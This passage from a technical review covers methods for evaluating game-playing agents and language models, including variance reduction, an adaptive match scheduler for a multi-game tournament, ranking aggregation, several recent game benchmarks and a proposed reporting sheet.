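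Like local best response, AIVAT needs the agent's probability for every action with every hand, so it is hard to use with language models. Correcting only for the cards, as an earlier method called MIVAT does, reduced the standard deviation to 21.29, which still cuts the number of hands needed by a third.

Choosing the value function after seeing the results can produce nonsense. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and professional players. When they fitted the value function to minimize the variance of the results, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other choices, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence both that each player had won and that each had lost. They also found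 that giving less weight to uncertain estimates can reduce the number of hands needed by up to a further 43%, though this can introduce bias.

### Thirty-nine models and ten games

Plomecka and colleagues describe the most complete attempt so far to keep such an evaluation running as new models appear. By November 2026, 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 episodes of ten games. The games are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, a bargaining game, a word game and a coin-collecting game. An episode is usually one game, but in poker it is a session of 100 hands. The models' usage fees came to about $1.44 million, 72.5% of it for poker.

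To save money, an adaptive scheduler leaves out matches whose result seems clear:

1. It starts with a target *T* for each pair of models in each seat order, which is 20 episodes in most games and 100 in poker.
2. It fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the results so far and computes its confidence *q* that the higher-rated model of each pair is really the stronger one.
3. If *q* is 95% or less, the target stays the same. Above that, the new target is *T* × (1 − *x*³), where *x* = (*q* − 0.95)/0.05.
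4. It schedules the episodes still needed, and repeats the calculation as results arrive.

With a target of 100 and a confidence of 98%, *x* is 0.6 and the new target is 78. Playing every scheduled pair to its full target would have cost about $3.81 million. Overall, the scheduler used 61.7% fewer episodes than that.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played 6,120 games. The scheduler needed only 1,462 of those games to produce a ranking that put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs gave 97.9% agreement. Most of the saving was therefore possible without the scheduler, although an even spread needed 60% of the tournament's games to match its accuracy.

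The scheduler is much less suitable for finding cycles. It can stop scheduling A against C once their results against other models strongly indicate that A is stronger. Pairs whose ratings differed by 500 points or more used only 15.5% of their full allocation, so if a low-rated model had a way of beating a high-rated one, there would be few games to show it. The chess test doesn't address this, because it compares one Bradley-Terry ranking with another. To find each agent's worst opponent, an evaluator should have every pair play a minimum number of games, whatever their ratings.

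Some matches are missing for other reasons. Six models were retired before newer ones arrived, so 293 of the 6,972 combinations of model pair and game were never played. Poker results stop in October, and only 28 models have any. Plomecka and colleagues fit their ratings to the existing results instead of filling the gaps with predictions. When they checked the 26 models that had played all ten games, only 5 of 325 pairs changed order. But the overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has no poker results, so its rank doesn't reflect how well it plays poker.

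### The combined leaderboard and the skill profiles

The leaderboard gives every game the same total weight and fits one Bradley-Terry strength per model. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. Plomecka and colleagues compared seven ways of combining the games. The same four models were the top four under six of them, and each alternative reversed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models.

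All seven methods use some kind of average, though. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines between dots to complete squares. Ranking each model by its worst game would put it at the bottom.

Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes each model has one transitive strength across all games. In simulations, they removed each model in turn and let the scheduler add it back, drawing results from the fitted ratings for each game. The three top models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, because the scheduler gave them more close matches and fewer easy ones than they had actually played. If one strength per model were correct, the choice of matches would not shift the ratings like this. The published confidence intervals, about 7 points each way, account only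 for chance in the game results.

Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 experts to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game requires planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. A model's score for each of these six skills is its average advantage over the other models, with more weight on the games that require more of that skill. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

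Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had almost equal ratings in the first release, at 247.0 and 243.3, though by November their ratings were further apart, at 248.2 and 221.8. Claude Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher on the other three skills. These are the results of their direct matches.

| Game | Claude Opus 5 won | Drawn | GPT-5.6 Sol won |
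|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin-collecting game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The table is more informative than the six skill scores. The experts rated chess as the game that demands the most planning, yet Claude Opus 5, with the higher planning score, lost all eight chess games. The language score depends mostly on the word game, which has a language rating of 4.56 while no other game exceeds 1.14, and Claude Opus 5 has no results for that game in the November data. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top on all six skills, although it came last in Dots and Boxes, which the experts gave 4 out of 5 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. Averaging over games hides that failure in both the skill profile and the leaderboard.

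These profiles measure skill in each game but not exploitability or diversity, and nobody trained an opponent to attack the models. Anybody with the data could find each model's worst result against the other models it played often enough, without running more matches.

### Other recent designs

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, published in January 2026, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) study how quickly different methods arrive at the right ranking. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, sees their scores and updates its ranking. With *m* agents, of which the evaluator cares about the top *k*, the error is

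$$\alpha \times (\text{share of the top } k \text{ missed}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{share of pairs in the wrong order}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{m-k}{m-1}$$

where the pairs are those among the true top *k*. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds for eight agents and a *k* of 3.

| Method | Artificial data | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
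| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

A method that put one wrong agent in its top three in every round would have an error of 0.24. Elo did well on both kinds of data, despite its known faults. Soft Condorcet Optimization did best on Atari, but the test favours it. Nobody knows the true ranking of the Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagrees least with those from individual games, and Soft Condorcet Optimization minimizes nearly the same disagreement. Most of the algorithms choose tasks and agents at random, so the experiment compares ranking methods more than ways of scheduling matches.

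Another way to reduce the number of games needed is to learn more from each one. The strategy game *Civilization V* takes language models hundreds of turns to finish, and an eight-player game produces only one winner. In *CivBench* (April 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, on every turn, each player's chance of winning. They rank the players by the average of these estimates, giving later turns more weight, and compute ratings from the rankings. They always place the winner first, which meant correcting the order in 146 of 551 games.

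The benchmark used 307 games to test seven language models, each in two configurations. The models set the strategy, and the game's built-in AI moved the units. Four of the 14 combinations of model and configuration were statistically indistinguishable from the built-in AI's own strategy, and none was clearly better. Ratings settled after roughly 20 to 60 games per combination. Running the models cost about $10,500, or $34 per game. The records also show playing style; for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 aimed for a scientific victory for 65% to 78% of the game, depending on the configuration.

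The estimates in Chen and colleagues' CivBench serve a similar purpose to AIVAT's value function but lack its main safeguard. AIVAT corrects the actual result, and errors in the value function average out. CivBench largely replaces the result with the estimate, so if the network undervalues an unusual but effective style of play, the rating will too. The network's predictions were slightly worse for kinds of players it had not trained on.

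*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) returns to plain win rates, after an earlier version used Elo ratings among the models' own programs. Each language model gets one hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*, and does this five times. Each finished program plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, for a total of 1,170 games per model. Because the opponents are fixed, McPheeters can add a model without replaying any games and compare models from different years.

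GPT-6 Astra came first in October 2026, but its programs won only 7% of games against the three strongest programs written by people. An average over all 13 opponents, three of which are simple demonstration programs, would hide this. Across five attempts, Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 percentage points apart, far more than luck in 234 games would explain. Reducing the effect of this variation requires more attempts rather than more games per program.

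The design's weakness is that the models can practise against the same 13 opponents they later face in the test. McPheeters found that how much a model practised against the strongest seven was the best predictor of its score. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model prepares for known opponents. Holding back a few opponents for the final test would show whether the programs can beat unfamiliar ones.

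### A minimal reporting sheet

The sheet below combines practices that researchers already use. For robustness, *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) proposes measuring both how well each agent copes across all the rule changes and how much each rule change affects all the agents. Reporting both helps distinguish a fragile agent from a rule change that makes the game harder for every agent.

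The dollar figures assume language models playing chess, which cost about $8 a game in Game Arena. Bargaining cost about $0.56 a game and a poker session about $35. Thousands of games may cost almost nothing for fast programs that run on the evaluator's own computers.

| What to publish | Example in practice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the agent, game and harness, time per move, and seats | Plomecka and colleagues | Record-keeping only |
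| The opponents, the reason for choosing them, and the result and number of games for every pair | McPheeters | No extra games |
| Average result with a confidence interval, and the number of games chosen in advance | Rubin | 784 games ($6,500) to detect a 55% win rate, 4,900 ($40,000) for 52% |
| Worst result against any opponent in the pool, measured again in fresh games | Mathieu and colleagues, without the fresh games | 400 games ($3,300) for an interval of 5 points each way |
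| Exploitability, or a lower bound with the attacker's method and training | *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* for exact values | Little in small games; 5% to 26% of the agent's own training compute in the attacks on KataGo |
| Results under changed rules or starting positions | *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* | Another full set of games for each change |
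| Style or variety, if the intended use depends on it | Chen and colleagues | Analysis of existing records |
| The ranking method, and which places change under other methods | Plomecka and colleagues | Computing time only |
| Results with people, if the claim is about people | *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* | $1,300 in payments to the player and three weeks for 20 games |

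Four of the nine lines need no extra games, so even a small laboratory can fill them in. Evaluators are most likely to skip exploitability and robustness because of the resources needed to measure them. If they do, they should write "not measured" on those lines so that readers don't mistake a high win rate for evidence that the agent is hard to beat.
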